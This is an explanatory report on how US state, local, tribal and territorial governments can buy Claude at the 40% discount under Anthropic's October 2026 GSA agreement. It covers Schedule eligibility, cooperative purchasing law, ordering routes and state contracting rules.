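# State and local government access to Claude under Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with GSA

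## What is the GSA purchasing system, and who could buy Claude through it before October 2026?

The American company Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models used to draft and summarise documents, search records and write software. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced an agreement that gives government buyers a 40% discount on Claude. Federal agencies and state, local, tribal and territorial governments can all get the discount, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026).

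GSA attached the discount to existing purchasing arrangements, some of which were already open to states and cities. It is hard to judge what the October agreement changed for state and local buyers without knowing how those arrangements work.

### Schedule contracts and the companies that hold them

GSA does much of the federal government's buying. In February 2026, GSA said it oversaw federal contracts for more than $116 billion in products and services. Its main purchasing tool is the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a standing catalogue of contracts at prices GSA has already negotiated. Sales through MAS were more than $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. "Multiple award" means that GSA gives contracts to many sellers of similar products or services, and the buyer chooses among them.

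A company can generally apply for a Schedule contract at any time. GSA checks that the applicant has the money, skills and equipment to deliver, and that its record of performance and business ethics is satisfactory. A GSA contracting officer must also compare its prices with competitors' contracts, past prices and current prices elsewhere, and find them "fair and reasonable". A successful applicant gets a five-year contract with three five-year renewal options, so the contract can last up to 20 years. GSA explains these rules in its guidance to buyers, along with the system's main attraction, which is speed.

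A company that signs a Schedule contract supplies nothing under it until a government office places an order. If a county's IT department wanted a few hundred software licences on the open market, it would have to find sellers, check that they were sound, and judge whether the price was fair. With a Schedule contract, GSA has already done most of that, so the county starts with a known seller and a known price.

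Government buyers often purchase products through a reseller, a company that holds a government contract and sells other firms' products under it. For Claude, the relevant reseller is Carahsoft Technology Corp. Selling through a reseller lets a software maker reach government customers without its own Schedule contract. Resellers also do work that a maker may not want to do. They arrange payment terms and logistics, provide staff who hold security clearances, and help integrate the software with the buyer's existing systems.

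The weakness of this model is that nobody bargains for the government as a whole. Laura Stanton, the acting head of the GSA division that runs these contracts, described resellers as "each negotiating independently with agencies," according to *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) from FedScoop, a federal technology news site. Two agencies could end up with different prices and terms for the same program, and neither could use the other's orders to bargain for a better deal.

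### What OneGov adds

OneGov is GSA's attempt to fix that. GSA launched the programme on 29 April 2025, promising to get standard terms and prices for technology by dealing directly with manufacturers. The deals it cited included a temporary 71% price cut for federal agencies on Google Workspace, Google's email and office software.

A Schedule price lasts as long as the contract carries it, whereas many OneGov prices are what GSA calls limited-time offers, which expire on a set date and restrict who may use them. *OneGov IT*, GSA's public page on the programme, presents the negotiated price as a common starting point. A federal agency can still negotiate a better price on a particular order, and it must still follow the normal ordering rules, such as obtaining quotes.

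OneGov also didn't eliminate resellers, at least not at the start. GSA acknowledges on the same page that many of the early offers went through them, and calls this an intentional transition period. For example, GSA signed the first OneGov deal for Claude with the reseller Carahsoft, not with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

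A legal dispute over that deal is the best public evidence of how a OneGov discount and a Schedule contract fit together. Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that also sells AI products to the government, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. In its decision of 18 December 2025, GAO described how GSA had modified Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract for information technology so that agencies could get two Claude products for $1 for one year. GAO dismissed the protest because it treats a modification as contract administration, which it does not review.

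Ask Sage had also argued that the change materially expanded the contract. GAO declined to consider this too, because Ask Sage was not an interested party. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) explains that Ask Sage's own products were on the same Carahsoft contract, which made it a supplier to Carahsoft and not a rival bidder. So GAO never ruled on whether the deal was proper. But it did describe the discount as an amendment to an existing Schedule contract, which is useful for state and local buyers to know because the expiry of a discount does not by itself end the underlying contract.

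GSA sets eligibility for each offer separately, so the contract and the discount can have different customers. On 7 May 2026, most entries in GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), the agency's running list of discounts, were labelled "Federal Agencies Only". But state and local governments could use the discount from ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities online, and tribal entities could use the one on Google Workspace. A product could therefore be in the catalogue for everyone while its discount was only for federal agencies, as happened with Claude in the space of a week.

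### The Schedule listing of 5 August 2025

On 5 August 2025, GSA announced that it had added Claude to the MAS, along with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The announcement discussed only federal agencies, so a state official reading only that would have had no reason to think it concerned states.

FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that the listing also gave state and local governments access, at a lower price. GSA's standing rules already allowed such access. Under cooperative purchasing, a programme based on federal statute, state and local governments may buy information technology from the Schedule. GSA's page on the programme, updated on 1 August, four days before the Claude announcement, covers counties, cities, tribal and territorial governments, and public schools and universities. The Claude listing didn't need to mention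 states because the programme already covered this kind of product.

There is good evidence that state and local governments had the right to buy Claude through the Schedule, but the practical value of that right is harder to judge. Neither GSA nor FedScoop gave the Schedule price or mentioned a state or city that had placed an order. Governments may also have lost the right for a time. GSA announced in February 2026 that it was removing Anthropic from the Schedule, although by 7 May its list of discounts again included the Schedule as a way to buy Claude.

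### The $1 offer of 12 August 2025

On 12 August 2025, a week after the listing, GSA announced that federal bodies could get Claude for $1. The offer covered Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial service for organisations, and Claude for Government, a version with the security authorisation that federal agencies need for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic would also give agencies technical help getting started.

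GSA's 2025 offer made Claude available to "all Branches of Gov", meaning the three branches of the federal government. Civilian executive agencies could order through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), while Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement first and use their own contracts. The offer did not cover state and local governments, so a federal court could have bought Claude for $1 while a county court would have paid the Schedule price. In its October 2026 headline, Anthropic promised Claude to "all levels of government", which includes the states.

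Carahsoft, the reseller, advertised access to Anthropic's frontier (most advanced) models on its sales page for the offer, *OneGov Initiative*, but the product details further down the page limited buyers to Haiku and Sonnet, the small and mid-sized Claude models. Carahsoft also stated that the $1 deal was available only on its own GSA Schedule contract. The discount and the ordinary listing therefore shared a contract, which probably made them even easier to confuse.

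It is unclear whether the $1 price was per agency or per user. GSA's August 2025 announcement put it at $1 per agency, and Carahsoft also priced the offer per organisation. By May 2026, GSA's list had it as $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 users would pay $1 under the first price and $10,000 under the second. GSA gave no reason on its list for the change, and may have altered the terms or only the description. Either price is very low for a year of commercial software, but states could not buy at either one.

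GSA charged so little because agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, Stanton told the press in September 2026, according to MeriTalk, another government technology outlet. In May 2026, another GSA official said agencies had placed more than 120 orders across all the OneGov AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argued that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk, while the real costs come later, once staff depend on the tool and the agency has lost its leverage over the renewal price. Her argument concerns federal agencies and applies less neatly to states and cities, which had no $1 trial through GSA. They did not come to depend on Claude at GSA's promotional price, but they also missed a year of learning to use it almost for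 free.

### How the $1 offer ended

GSA had promised access for "up to" a year. Under Carahsoft's terms, both the offer and the access ended after 10 August 2026, so an agency that signed up late got less time for its $1. GSA's list still showed that end date in May 2026.

GSA then extended the offer's end date twice. By August 2026 its OneGov page listed 30 September, and the offer was still only for federal agencies. On 17 September GSA changed the date to 31 October, according to a website update reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) notes that this left Google's Gemini deal as the only OneGov deal due to expire at the end of September. Both extensions gave federal users more time, and neither report mentions opening the offer to states.

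By then OpenAI had already replaced its $1 offer for ChatGPT. Its new OneGov agreement, which GSA announced earlier in September, charged agencies for what they used and was open to state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic's agreement made the same changes on 27 October, four days before its own $1 offer was due to end. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) described the agreement as following OpenAI's lead on pricing.

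The October 2026 agreement replaced the $1 price for federal agencies with a 40% discount. States, cities and tribes had never had the $1 price, so the discount made Claude cheaper for them. They had already been able to buy it through the Schedule since August 2025.

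## What does the October 2026 agreement offer state and local governments?

State and local governments get the 40% discount, with no minimum order, until 31 January 2029. Anthropic has also promised to help them use Claude. Anthropic and GSA describe the agreement differently, and some of the differences affect what a state can buy at the discounted price.

Anthropic's announcement of 27 October is the longer account. The shorter one is GSA's *Buy SI*, an ordering page that the agency last updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the federal government's label for AI since September.)

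| | Anthropic, 27 October | GSA, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 40% | 40%, "on tokens" |
| Products | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government, Claude API | Claude Enterprise |
| Non-federal buyers | State, local, tribal, territorial | State, local, tribal, territorial |
| End date | None given | January 2029 |
| Minimum spend | None | No mention |
| Ways to buy | Directly or through the Schedule now; cloud providers later | Contact a reseller |
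| Adoption support | "In the coming weeks" | No mention |

GSA also issued a news release on 27 October. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) includes several details missing from the table, drawn from that release and a story from Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site.

### A discount on tokens

A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that AI companies use to measure and bill for the use of their models. Customers pay for the tokens they use instead of a fixed fee, which GSA calls consumption-based pricing. Summarising a 200-page planning file therefore costs much more than redrafting an email, because Claude has more text to process. If a county's tokens would normally cost $1,000 a month, the 40% discount reduces the bill to $600.

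Anthropic describes the 40% discount as applying to its products, while GSA describes it as applying to tokens. The difference matters only if a product has another charge, such as a monthly fee per user. Read literally, GSA's version would not discount that fee.

For Claude, GSA has ruled out a minimum order and Anthropic has ruled out a minimum spend, but neither the announcement nor the ordering page mentions access fees. In its September news release on a parallel deal with OpenAI, GSA promised no minimum orders, no spending commitment and no platform-access fee. OpenAI said this meant dropping a monthly charge of $15 per user, according to MeriTalk.

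The lack of a minimum probably matters most to small governments. A town could in principle give Claude to five employees and pay only for what those five used. On its ordering page, GSA similarly advises buyers to start with a small group of users and measure the results before making a large purchase.

### Claude Enterprise, or all of Claude?

The discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. The first two were also part of the $1 offer. The API lets an organisation's own software call Claude. A state benefits agency might use it to have Claude check each incoming application for missing documents, without any employee opening a chat window.

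GSA lists only Claude Enterprise. If that list were complete, a health department whose security rules required Claude for Government would get no discount, and neither would a state that built its own software on the API.

The list is probably abbreviated. GSA gives each AI company one row on the page, and OpenAI's row lists only "ChatGPT Enterprise". But GSA said in September that OpenAI's discount also covered ChatGPT models in environments authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services at set security levels. Anthropic's row may also leave out part of its deal.

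GSA's October release supports the same reading. According to Constantin, GSA said in the release that the discount covers token-based usage across all Claude models available to the government. A model is the underlying AI system, a product is the service through which a customer uses it, and several products can use the same model. GSA would hardly discount every model if it meant to exclude two of the three main ways of using them.

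Anthropic's longer list is therefore more likely to be right. A government that wants Claude for Government or the API should still ask the seller for a written quote that names the product and applies the 40% discount.

The choice of models also looks wider than under the $1 offer, which Carahsoft limited to Haiku and Sonnet, but it may not include every Anthropic model. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release for safety reasons, and a discount on models "available to the government" does not entitle a state to a model that Anthropic chooses not to sell it.

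### Are states and cities really included?

Wilkinson reported in FedScoop on 27 October that "federal agencies will have access" to the discount, and did not mention states or cities. A state official relying on FedScoop could easily have concluded that the deal was only for federal agencies.

GSA's ordering page is better evidence, because GSA decides who may use each OneGov offer. Four weeks after the announcement, GSA still listed Claude there as open to "All federal, state, local, territorial, tribal" buyers.

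FedScoop's wording probably reflects the way GSA presents these deals. GSA's announcement of the OpenAI agreement referred to "federal agencies" in the subtitle and "the federal government" in the opening sentence. It mentioned state, local and tribal governments only in the last of three bullet points. GSA's August 2025 Schedule announcement also focused on the federal government.

Claude and ChatGPT are unusual among GSA's AI offers in being open to states. GSA limits its discounted products from Google, Perplexity and xAI to federal buyers. Those three cost less than 50 cents per agency, whereas Claude and ChatGPT charge by the token. This pricing difference may explain why only some of the offers are open to states, but that is a guess, because GSA's page doesn't give a reason. A supplier that charges an agency 47 cents has good reason to limit how many agencies can sign up, while one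 that still collects 60% of its normal price on every token can probably afford to serve thousands of counties.

### How long the discount lasts

The discount runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029, according to a GSA website that Nextgov/FCW cited and Constantin relayed. GSA's ordering page lists only the month it ends. Anthropic's announcement gave no end date, so anyone who read only the announcement could think the discount is permanent.

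Counting back 27 months from the end date gives a start date of 1 November 2026, the day after the $1 offer ended, although Anthropic told governments on 27 October that they could buy at the discount "today". The difference of a few days doesn't affect governments buying now.

The fixed end date matters more, because governments that buy later get the discount for less time. A county that takes until July 2027 to approve a purchase would have 19 months at the lower price. Most states budget from July to June, so the discount will end seven months into their 2028–29 budget year. They will have to plan for the other five months without knowing the price.

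It is also unclear whether January 2029 is the deadline for placing an order or the end of discounted token prices. A state that signs a one-year order at the start of December 2028 would get twelve months of discounted use in the first case but only two in the second. Carahsoft ended the $1 offer and the access bought under it on the same day, which is a reason for caution, but that deal had different terms.

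### What is available now and what comes later

Anthropic said in October that governments could already get the discount by buying from it directly or through the Schedule. The discount would extend to purchases through cloud providers "in the coming months".

That delay affects governments that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which let customers run AI models alongside their other cloud computing. Anthropic recommends both services to agencies that build their own tools. It advertised the discount as applying "across every product surface", but said in the same sentence that the cloud providers would come later. A state that already pays for Claude through its Amazon bill may therefore not have received the 40% discount in November. By contrast, GSA listed "supported cloud marketplaces" among the ways to order OpenAI's models and gave no later date for them.

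The adoption-support programme was also still to come when Anthropic announced the deal. Anthropic said it would help agencies "implement and make the most of their Claude use", following the practices it uses with private companies, and would begin bringing those practices to the public sector "in the coming weeks". In the announcement, Anthropic didn't explain what the help consists of, whether it costs extra, or whether a small county would get the same help as a federal department, though it referred to "public sector partners", a term broad enough to include counties.

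The promise of support is not entirely new, since the $1 offer included technical help for federal agencies. OpenAI's equivalent is more clearly defined. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's public listing for that deal, lists training, deployment guidance, reusable materials, webinars and office hours. A large state with its own AI team might not need such help, but a county with two IT staff could end up not using Claude at all without it. It would therefore be risky for such a county to buy on the strength of Anthropic's programme before the company sets out what it includes.

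### Terms the public descriptions leave out

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's ordering page gives the price to which the 40% discount applies. It could be Anthropic's ordinary commercial price or the price on the GSA Schedule, which may be different. GSA sometimes specifies the starting price. In August 2026, it listed a data security product from Everfox, also open to state and local buyers, at 50% off "the commercial list price".

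A percentage discount also doesn't fix the price. If Anthropic raised its token prices by 10%, a government with a 40% discount would pay 10% more, unless the contract prevents it. A constant discount alone would not guarantee the "stable, discounted pricing" that GSA promised when it announced the OpenAI agreement.

The OpenAI agreement has other terms that would matter to a state if they also applied to Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, GSA's listing for that agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections". Such a clause generally commits the seller to giving the customer a price at least as good as comparable customers get. OpenAI must also send GSA data on usage and cost savings, with a checkpoint after one year to assess progress.

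A state might welcome the price protection but be warier of the reporting, which could give a federal agency figures on state employees' use of AI. The post doesn't specify whether OpenAI's reports cover state and local customers, or what GSA could change at the checkpoint.

Nobody has publicly confirmed any of these three terms for Claude. The two agreements have much in common, including their 27-month length and a discount on tokens, so Anthropic's may well have similar clauses. But GSA negotiated a different discount with each company, and may have negotiated different protections too. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's agreement includes GSA's standard AI terms for safeguarding government data, which GSA said were part of the OpenAI agreement.

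Some of the answers may be in a discount sheet that GSA keeps for buyers. The sheet has the latest details of each OneGov agreement and how to redeem it. GSA restricts it to "authenticated government users" and does not say whether a city or county login qualifies. An official who can't open it would have to get the terms from GSA or the reseller, preferably in writing and before placing an order.

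## Which governments and public bodies are eligible?

Nearly every public body in the United States, including school districts and public universities, can order Claude through the Schedule, but private companies and most nonprofits cannot. Eligibility for the October discount is less clear, because neither Anthropic nor GSA has publicly explained the discount's legal basis, and their lists of eligible governments don't mention schools or universities.

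### The law behind cooperative purchasing

Congress created cooperative purchasing in the E-Government Act of 2002, which took effect in April 2003. The Act added subsection (c) to 40 U.S.C. 502, *Services for other entities*. The subsection allows the head of GSA to open "Federal supply schedules", the older legal name for the MAS, to state and local governments buying computer equipment, software and related services. Congress added security and firefighting equipment in 2008.

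GSA's current regulation, *Use of Federal Supply Schedule Contracts by Eligible Non-Federal Entities*, limits the programme to two parts of the Schedule: Information Technology, and Security and Protection. A county can therefore use it to buy software but not office furniture. Claude almost certainly qualifies, since GSA put the earlier $1 offer on Carahsoft's information technology contract. Separate programmes for disasters and public health emergencies cover more of the Schedule, but a county doesn't need them to buy Claude for everyday work.

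Congress used the word "may," so GSA is permitted but not required to open the Schedule to states. Under the regulation, GSA can deny or restrict a non-federal body's use of Schedule contracts, for example after a change in the contracts' terms.

Congress defined "State or local government" to include "any State, local, regional, or tribal government, or any instrumentality thereof". It specified that instrumentalities include local educational agencies (mostly school districts) and institutions of higher education. Congress did not define "instrumentality", but the word usually means a body that a government creates or controls to do public work. Most of the difficult cases depend on its meaning.

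### Which bodies qualify

| Body | Can it order from the Schedule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State department | Yes | Part of a state government |
| County | Yes | Local government |
| City police force | Yes | Part of a city government |
| School district | Yes | Local educational agency |
| Public university | Yes | Public institution of higher education |
| Public hospital | Depends on its legal status | Must be an instrumentality of a state or local government |
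| Transit authority | Probably | Likely an instrumentality or a regional government |
| Tribal government | Yes, if federally recognised | Named in the 2002 law, with a special rule for Alaska |
| Territorial agency | Yes | Separate federal law |
| Charter school | Doubtful | GSA has excluded charter schools |
| Private university or other nonprofit | No, with a few exceptions | Needs a federal law of its own |
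| Private contractor | No | Cannot use its customer's eligibility |

Ordinary departments should have little trouble qualifying. GSA publishes a searchable list of eligible bodies and generally treats every office of a listed government as eligible too, so a listed city's police force doesn't need a separate entry.

In *Eligibility Determinations*, a web page from the COVID-19 pandemic, GSA confirmed that a hospital has the same access as state and local governments if it is an instrumentality of one. A hospital that a county runs as one of its departments would easily meet that test, but a nonprofit company that leases the building from the county and runs the hospital probably would not.

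Transit authorities face the same question. An earlier version of GSA's eligibility page gave municipal water districts and metropolitan 9-1-1 districts as examples of instrumentalities. Like them, a transit authority is a public body that provides one service and often has its own board. An authority that several counties run together might also count as a regional government. A private company that operates the buses under contract would not qualify as either.

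**Schools and universities.** School districts qualify, but private schools don't. Eligibility is less clear for charter schools. They are publicly funded and many states treat them as public schools, but GSA noted on the earlier version of its page that "private/charter schools" did not count as public local educational agencies. A charter school that is legally part of a school district may have a better case than one run by a separate nonprofit, but either should ask GSA before relying on the Schedule.

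The statute is less clear about private universities. Its definition of "institution of higher education", taken from the Higher Education Act, covers private nonprofit colleges as well as public ones. But the statute mentions these institutions only as examples of government instrumentalities, and a private university such as Harvard is not one. GSA reads the law the same way. *Overview of the Eligibility Process* (2024), its briefing for companies that hold GSA contracts, gives public colleges and universities as examples.

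**Tribes.** The 2002 law covers federally recognised tribes in the lower 48 states. For Alaska, it names the Alaska Native regional and village corporations instead, so a tribal council there may have to rely on a different law, such as the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act. Tribes that run programmes under agreements made through that Act can use the Schedule for those programmes, and can buy more than technology and security products. GSA also lists tribally controlled schools and tribal housing bodies as eligible under separate laws.

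**Territories.** The 2002 definition omits territories, but a separate law, *Insular government purchases* in the U.S. Code, authorises the governments of Puerto Rico, Guam, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands to buy through GSA. An agency of Guam's government can therefore order Claude. It is less certain that a city in Puerto Rico can, because the law names only the territorial governments. Congress gave Washington, D.C. access to GSA's services alongside federal agencies.

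Under GSA's rules, an eligible body can't transfer its eligibility to a contractor, and it can't buy products for resale without specific authorisation. A company that runs a county's benefits call centre therefore couldn't use its county contract to order Claude. GSA's regulation doesn't address whether the county could buy Claude and give accounts to the company's staff, so a county planning to do this should get an answer from GSA and the seller before ordering.

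Most nonprofits are ineligible, even if they do public work with public money, as a homeless shelter with a city grant does. The exceptions are eligible under separate federal laws, which often limit what they may buy. GSA lists Howard University, a private institution, as one exception. Certain nonprofits for blind or severely disabled people are also eligible, but only when supplying goods or services to the federal government.

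If neither a public body nor its parent government is on GSA's list, the body can email GSA and ask for a decision on its eligibility. GSA asks what type of body it is and requests supporting documents, such as articles of incorporation or recent financial statements. It makes sense for a hospital or transit authority with an unusual legal structure to do this before negotiating a purchase.

### Either side can decline

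State and local governments don't have to use the Schedule, and they account for a small part of its sales. In *Updated Guidance for Non-Federal Entities Access to Federal Supply Schedules* (2023), GSA put Schedule sales to non-federal bodies at just over $780 million for fiscal year 2022. That is about 1.5% of the $52.5 billion in total Schedule sales for 2025, although the figures are three years apart.

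The seller can refuse as well. Congress made sales to state and local governments voluntary for companies on the Schedule, and GSA sets out the procedure in a contract clause with the same title as its regulation (2024). The seller has five business days to reject a non-federal order "for any reason", or 24 hours if the buyer uses a purchase card. A seller that misses the deadline has accepted the order.

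The company that holds the Schedule contract decides whether to accept a state or local government's order for Claude. That company is probably a reseller, as it was for the $1 offer. A reseller has little reason to turn away a paying customer, but it could decline an order because of the government's own legal terms. Many states and cities must include certain terms in every contract they sign. GSA lets them add those terms to a Schedule order if they don't conflict with the underlying contract, and advises the seller to review them before accepting. A city with unusual requirements should send them to the reseller early.

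Once the seller accepts an order from a state or city, the two have a separate contract. The federal government is not liable if the seller fails to deliver, and the seller can't ask it to cover an unpaid bill. If the two sides can't settle a dispute, they can take it to a state or federal court.

Neither Anthropic nor GSA has said whether the October agreement limits the seller's right to refuse orders. If it doesn't, the seller could reject an order from a city that is eligible for the discount.

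### The legal basis of the October discount

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor GSA's ordering page cites a law that entitles non-federal governments to the discount. Wilkinson, who reported on GSA's statement the same day, didn't cite one either. Eligibility probably depends on how a government buys Claude.

To get the 40% discount on Schedule orders, a state or local government probably needs both the 2002 cooperative purchasing law, which lets it order from the contract, and the October agreement, which provides the lower price. Governments that can generally order only through cooperative purchasing aren't guaranteed a OneGov price, and the $1 offer was limited to federal buyers. GSA's ordering page describes OneGov technology deals in general as open to state, local, territorial and tribal buyers "by agreement".

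Cooperative purchasing covers only orders under Schedule contracts, so it does not cover direct purchases from Anthropic. A state that signs an ordinary commercial contract with Anthropic would be relying on the company's promise of a discount, and the state's own procurement law would have to allow the purchase.

There is some doubt about whether schools and universities are eligible. Anthropic's phrase, "state, local, tribal and territorial governments", is much closer to GSA's regulation than to the 2002 definition, which includes regional governments and leaves out territories. The regulation defines a non-federal entity as any state, local, territorial or tribal government "or any instrumentality thereof", and gives local educational agencies and institutions of higher education as examples. Anthropic lists the same four levels of government but does not mention instrumentalities.

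The omission is probably shorthand. GSA has been imprecise in these lists before. Its September announcement of the OpenAI deal left out territories, but its ordering page now includes them. If Anthropic and GSA meant "state" and "local" in the usual GSA sense, the discount also covers school districts and public universities.

A state university with 40,000 students could use far more Claude than most city governments, so Anthropic may not have meant to sell to all those students at 40% off. Its announcement is about helping "public servants", and all its examples involve government agencies or critical infrastructure. A public university should ask the seller to confirm in writing that it qualifies for the discount, and whether the discount covers students as well as staff.

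## How does an eligible body place an order?

State and local governments can now order Claude at the discounted price from a reseller on the Schedule or directly from Anthropic. They can also buy Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, but in October Anthropic promised only that the discount would be available there in "the coming months". Each government can use only the routes that its state's purchasing law allows.

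### Ordering from a reseller

For Claude, GSA tells buyers to "Contact reseller" but doesn't name one. Carahsoft is the obvious company to call because the $1 offer was on its Schedule contract and it has an email address just for Anthropic sales. Carahsoft's *Contracts & Ordering* page offers the Schedule to all its government customers and cites the 2002 federal law that opened it to state and local governments. Other resellers could sell Claude if they have added it to their own Schedule contracts.

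A county that searches for Carahsoft's Claude price may find an old one, such as the $1 federal price still listed in a July 2026 Carahsoft purchase guide. The county should ask for a new quote instead.

Carahsoft's *C3 Government Procurement Contracts*, a list of the contracts through which it sells another AI company's products, shows its Schedule contract running until 21 August 2028, five months before the discount ends. GSA can extend the contract, and probably will if Carahsoft remains in good standing, but a county planning an order for late 2028 should first check that it has.

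### Buying directly from Anthropic

Governments that want to buy directly can contact the Public Sector team at Anthropic. GSA doesn't list this route for Claude.

Buying directly from Anthropic avoids a reseller but probably gives up the legal advantages of the Schedule. A company can sell directly through the Schedule if it holds its own Schedule contract. GSA arranged this for the AI company Perplexity, calling it a first for a frontier AI platform, and federal agencies can order Perplexity's product from GSA Advantage, GSA's online shop. GSA still sends Claude buyers to a reseller, which suggests that Anthropic has no such contract. This could change before 2029, because GSA plans to move more OneGov deals to direct contracts over time.

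Without a Schedule contract, a county buying from Anthropic has to follow its ordinary purchasing rules. That may be easy for a small order, because many local governments let staff make purchases below a dollar limit without formal bids. A five-person trial could well fall below that limit. But the county pays by the token and can't know the total in advance, so it should set a spending cap below the limit.

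For a larger order, the county might try to justify a sole-source purchase, which means buying without competition because only one supplier can meet the need. The federal health department planned a sole-source contract for Claude models in October, as Constantin noted. The county would have to explain why ChatGPT couldn't meet its need, which could be difficult because GSA offers ChatGPT to the same buyers at a larger discount.

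### Buying through a cloud provider

On 25 November, GSA's ordering page still listed buying through a reseller as the only way to get the 40% discount. A state that runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI should assume the cloud discount has not started until its provider confirms the new price in writing.

In August 2026, GSA listed OneGov discounts on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, but both were for federal agencies only, so state and local governments couldn't use them.

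The main advantage of the cloud route is that the state may not need a new contract. If its existing Amazon contract covers Bedrock, a department could start using Claude within days. The department would pay more per token until the discount arrived, but for a small pilot that might cost less than running a separate purchase.

### Why federal eligibility is not enough

The federal law on cooperative purchasing does not exempt a county from its state's bidding rules. States generally require public bodies to invite competing bids or proposals for larger purchases, with exceptions that vary by state.

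Many states let a county use a contract that another government has already put out to bid, a practice known as piggybacking. But GSA does not make Schedule sellers compete for a single award, so a state that allows piggybacking only on competitively bid contracts may reject the Schedule unless it has a separate law allowing the use of GSA contracts.

Texas, New York and New Mexico all have such laws, with different conditions:

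- **Texas.** The Local Government Code lets cities and counties buy from GSA's schedules. A purchase made this way satisfies any state law that would otherwise require competitive bids.
- **New York.** The General Municipal Law lets local governments buy information technology from the schedules without bidding. They must first consider whether the purchase would save money once they have counted delivery and other charges.
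- **New Mexico.** The Procurement Code lets a public purchasing office skip bidding if the price is no higher than the seller's GSA price. The seller must have agreed in writing to extend its GSA terms, and the purchase order must identify the contract.

With the same Carahsoft quote, a Texas county could place its order, but a New York county would first need to record its cost comparison, and a New Mexico county would first need a letter from Carahsoft. In a state with no such law, the county might have to seek bids and compare the GSA price with the other offers.

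Government offices may also have to follow internal rules. Idaho has a cloud contract with Carahsoft, but agencies supported by the state's IT office must follow that office's process when they use it, according to the Idaho Division of Purchasing's *Carahsoft Technology Corporation* page. The State of Arkansas' *State Contracts* page lists a similar group of cloud contracts as not mandatory, which leaves agencies freer to buy elsewhere. When a state makes a software contract mandatory, its agencies may have to use it even if GSA's price is lower.

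### Paying with federal grant money

The main rules for purchases made with federal grant money are in the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide regulation on grant spending. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, states and tribes follow the same purchasing procedures for grant money as for their own funds. Counties, cities, school districts and public universities must also meet federal standards on competition and record-keeping.

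The Guidance encourages local governments to share contracts where appropriate, so a county can use a cooperative contract for a grant purchase. The county must still document how the purchase met the competition requirements and, for larger orders, analyse the cost or price. A GSA price does not necessarily meet both requirements, even though GSA is a federal agency. The agency that awarded the grant may have stricter conditions, so the county should ask it before ordering.

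A grant can also cover only costs that benefit the funded work. If a county buys Claude for 200 employees, 20 of whom work on a federally funded housing programme, it can't charge the whole bill to the housing grant. Token billing could make the bill easier to split if the county can separate those 20 employees' use from everyone else's.

### State contracts and cooperative contracts

A county that can't use the Schedule directly may be able to use a contract its state has already approved. Carahsoft holds many of these, some based on its GSA contract. However, it can't necessarily sell every product under each contract, and only the price list for its Texas contract includes Anthropic.

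| Contract | Built on | Who can use it | Ends | Covers Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Multiple Award Schedule (CMAS) | Carahsoft's GSA contract | State, local and education bodies in California | August 2028 | Not confirmed |
| Pennsylvania | Carahsoft's GSA contract | Pennsylvania state purchasers | August 2028 | Not confirmed |
| New Mexico | Carahsoft's GSA contract | State, local and education bodies in New Mexico | April 2027 | Not confirmed |
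| Texas Department of Information Resources | Texas's own contract | State, local and education bodies in Texas; others with prior approval | May 2027, with options to extend | Anthropic software, at 2% off list |
| Iowa | The Texas contract | State, local and education bodies in Iowa | May 2027 | Probably |
| NASPO ValuePoint | A contract awarded by Utah | Participating states, schools and local agencies | September 2036 | Not confirmed |

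California, Pennsylvania and New Mexico have each based a state contract on Carahsoft's GSA Schedule contract. A California school district, for example, can order through CMAS under its own state's contract, which makes it easier to show that the purchase is legal.

The 40% discount is less certain to carry over. If GSA added it to Carahsoft's Schedule contract, as it did with the $1 offer, state contracts that update automatically would include it, but those that copied GSA's products and prices on a fixed date would not. Buyers can ask their state's purchasing office which kind it has. California's state and local governments can instead use the state's separate agreement with Anthropic for a 50% discount, according to Nitzberg's *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI* (2026).

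Carahsoft's *Appendix C*, the price list for its Texas contract, includes Anthropic software at 2% off list price and related services at 1.99% off. Iowa, whose contract is based on the Texas one, has posted the same price list on its bidding website.

A government could have a valid contract for Claude and still miss most of the saving. If the 40% discount also applies to the list price, tokens listed at $60,000 would cost $36,000 under the October agreement and $58,800 at the Texas rate. The Texas price list predates the October agreement, so Carahsoft may since have agreed to a lower price. A Texas agency should ask Carahsoft to match the October discount and, if it refuses, consider ordering from the Schedule instead.

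**NASPO ValuePoint** is the cooperative purchasing arm of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One state runs the competition for a contract, and other states can then sign up to use it. Carahsoft (2026) announced in March that Utah, the lead state, had awarded it a new contract for cloud services and software. The contract is open to participating states, educational institutions and local agencies. Because Utah ran a competition, this contract may satisfy a piggybacking law that the GSA Schedule would not.

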